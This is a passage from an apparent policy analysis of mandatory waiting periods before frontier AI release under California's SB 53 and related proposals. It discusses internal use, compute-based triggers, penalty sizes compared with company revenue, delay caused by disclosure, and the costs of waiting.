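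A long wait before release could even encourage companies to keep their best models to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies may increasingly do this anyway, to gain an advantage over competitors. A 90-day wait that applied only to release would give them another reason to keep models internal.

Companies' own safety promises often have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Amazon promised not to deploy a model above certain risk thresholds without suitable safeguards, but didn't promise to pause development. It was also unclear whether Amazon's promise covered internal use. SB 53 makes large developers keep such promises, but it doesn't extend them to training.

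The government's voluntary reviews may go further than SB 53 here. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI — but they're classified* (2026), relying on leaks to Axios, reports that a developer's employees have limited use of a new model during the 30-day review. If that is accurate, the review could slow the developer's research as well as its launch. The rules are classified, so outsiders can't check how strict the limit is.

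*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes advance notice of training runs. A legislature could delay training directly by adding a waiting period to that notice. The planned start of training would then be *R* in the formula. A company that wanted to start on day 60 and faced a 30-day wait would have to file the notice by day 30.

The early text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required a developer to determine before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination" about the model. In spring 2024 lawmakers turned this requirement into an optional exemption from some duties. In both versions the developer made the judgment itself, so it would not have had to wait for an official's approval.

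A rule based on training compute might also miss some dangerous models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major frontier AI law assumes that capabilities come mainly from ever larger pretraining runs, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by counting later training too. But a developer who improved a finished model by letting it reason for longer before answering would use no extra training compute and wouldn't trigger a new filing.

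Internal use is harder still to regulate because it has no launch date. Kwon and Casper observe that companies can adjust internal systems continuously, and that the California and New York laws require disclosures about "extensive" internal use without defining it. A 30-day wait after every adjustment would stop the work. A legislature could instead require a wait only at a few specific events, such as the first time a model gets permission to launch training runs. That wait would directly delay AI research.

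Regulators would also need to know when the event had happened. Customers and researchers notice a public release, but only insiders see a change in a model's permissions. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. A law on internal use would probably need inspectors too, or at least employees willing to report violations.

### Penalties and the value of an early launch

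A company might ignore a waiting period if the penalty were small enough. The maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million. In May 2026 Anthropic put its annual revenue run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, at more than $47 billion. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes.

This is the whole company's revenue, not one model's, and most of it would keep coming in if a new model were late. Suppose Anthropic could launch a model 30 days early by breaking the law and paying $1 million. It would break even if the model brought in an extra $33,000 a day over those 30 days, or about 0.03 percent of the company's daily revenue. The threshold would be somewhat higher in practice, because serving customers costs money.

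A penalty of $1 million a day, as in the FRONTIER Act, would come to $30 million over the same month. To cover that, the model would have to add nearly 0.8 percent to the company's revenue that month, which a successful new model could easily do. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be about $1.4 billion, or 11 days of revenue. Anthropic's framework also recommends penalties that rise with a company's global revenue, so that they don't become trivial as it grows.

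The company would also consider how likely regulators were to fine it. If it put the chance at only one in ten, even the $1.4 billion fine would have an expected cost of $140 million. An injunction is a stronger deterrent than a small fine because the company can't treat it as the price of launching early.

### Delay without a waiting period

Critics could object that disclosure can delay a model even if the law doesn't make anyone wait. A company that has to publish its test results may postpone a launch to avoid bad publicity or creating evidence for lawsuits against it. Disclosure can also prompt another authority to act.

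Events in 2026 support part of this objection. After OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for federal agencies, the government asked it to limit the model, which led to a two-week restricted rollout, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*. De Mooy thinks AI companies probably calculated that resisting such pressure would hurt them more than complying. But the preview was voluntary, so this episode doesn't show that SB 53 causes delay.

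Liability is a weaker substitute for a waiting period when the possible harm is catastrophic. Khan notes that a lawsuit after a biological attack wouldn't undo the attack. The fear of a lawsuit might still make a company careful before release, but a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat stops growing once the damages exceed its assets. The threat may also have less effect on a company that believes its model is safe.

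Customers could also delay a model. OpenAI's proposal would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not been through a recognized safety evaluation. A developer that wanted to sell to those agencies at launch would have to finish the evaluation first, though it could sell to everyone else in the meantime.

Disclosure may also lead to stricter laws later. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way to collect evidence for future policy. If developers' reports persuaded California to adopt a waiting period in 2028, SB 53 would have contributed to any resulting delays, but the waiting period would come too late for a dangerous model released in 2027.

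The objection is therefore right that disclosure can cause delay without a waiting period, but only if a company is worried, a customer insists or an official has another power to use. A legislature that wants a predictable delay has to write it into the law.

### The costs of waiting

A waiting period delays a model's benefits along with its dangers. A one-month wait for a model that finds software flaws, for example, means hospitals and banks go another month without it. If criminals already have a similar tool, the wait may leave those institutions less safe.

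Suppose each 30-day wait costs users $100 million in lost benefits, and a disaster would cause $1 billion in damage, which is the threshold in SB 53. The wait would be worth its cost only if it prevented a disaster in at least one out of ten releases. If a disaster would cause $100 billion in damage, one out of a thousand would be enough. These figures are invented and leave out deaths, but they show why the case for waiting depends so much on the worst outcomes.

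The case for delay also depends on how people use the time. The Blaze points out that a review gives institutions a chance to fix their weaknesses before attackers get the model, but also gives China time to catch up. That drawback is smaller if the American developer can keep using the model internally, since it can go on improving the model during the review.

A business can plan around a fixed 30-day wait much more easily than around a review of unknown length. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) warns that government reviews could affect when businesses get the AI products they plan to use. De Mooy considers security reviews before release reasonable in principle, but wants time limits and published thresholds for which models they cover.

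A legislature could lower the total cost by making the standard wait short and extending it only for models with weak evidence of safety. *The case for mandatory pre deployment safety audits*, a forum post, argues for a similar rule. A developer with a strong safety case could go ahead, but otherwise it would have to wait until it showed that it could manage the risk. Developers would then have a financial reason to produce good evidence. None of these proposals includes data on how long the reviews would take, so any estimate of the cost is a guess.

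A waiting period could also let defenders use the model before its general release. The June 2 order doesn't quite do this, because the government's 30 days come before the other trusted partners get access. Giving a hospital a model to protect its network would probably count as deployment under SB 53, since the main purpose isn't to develop or evaluate the model. If California added a waiting period, it would need an exception for defenders, and someone would have to decide who qualified.
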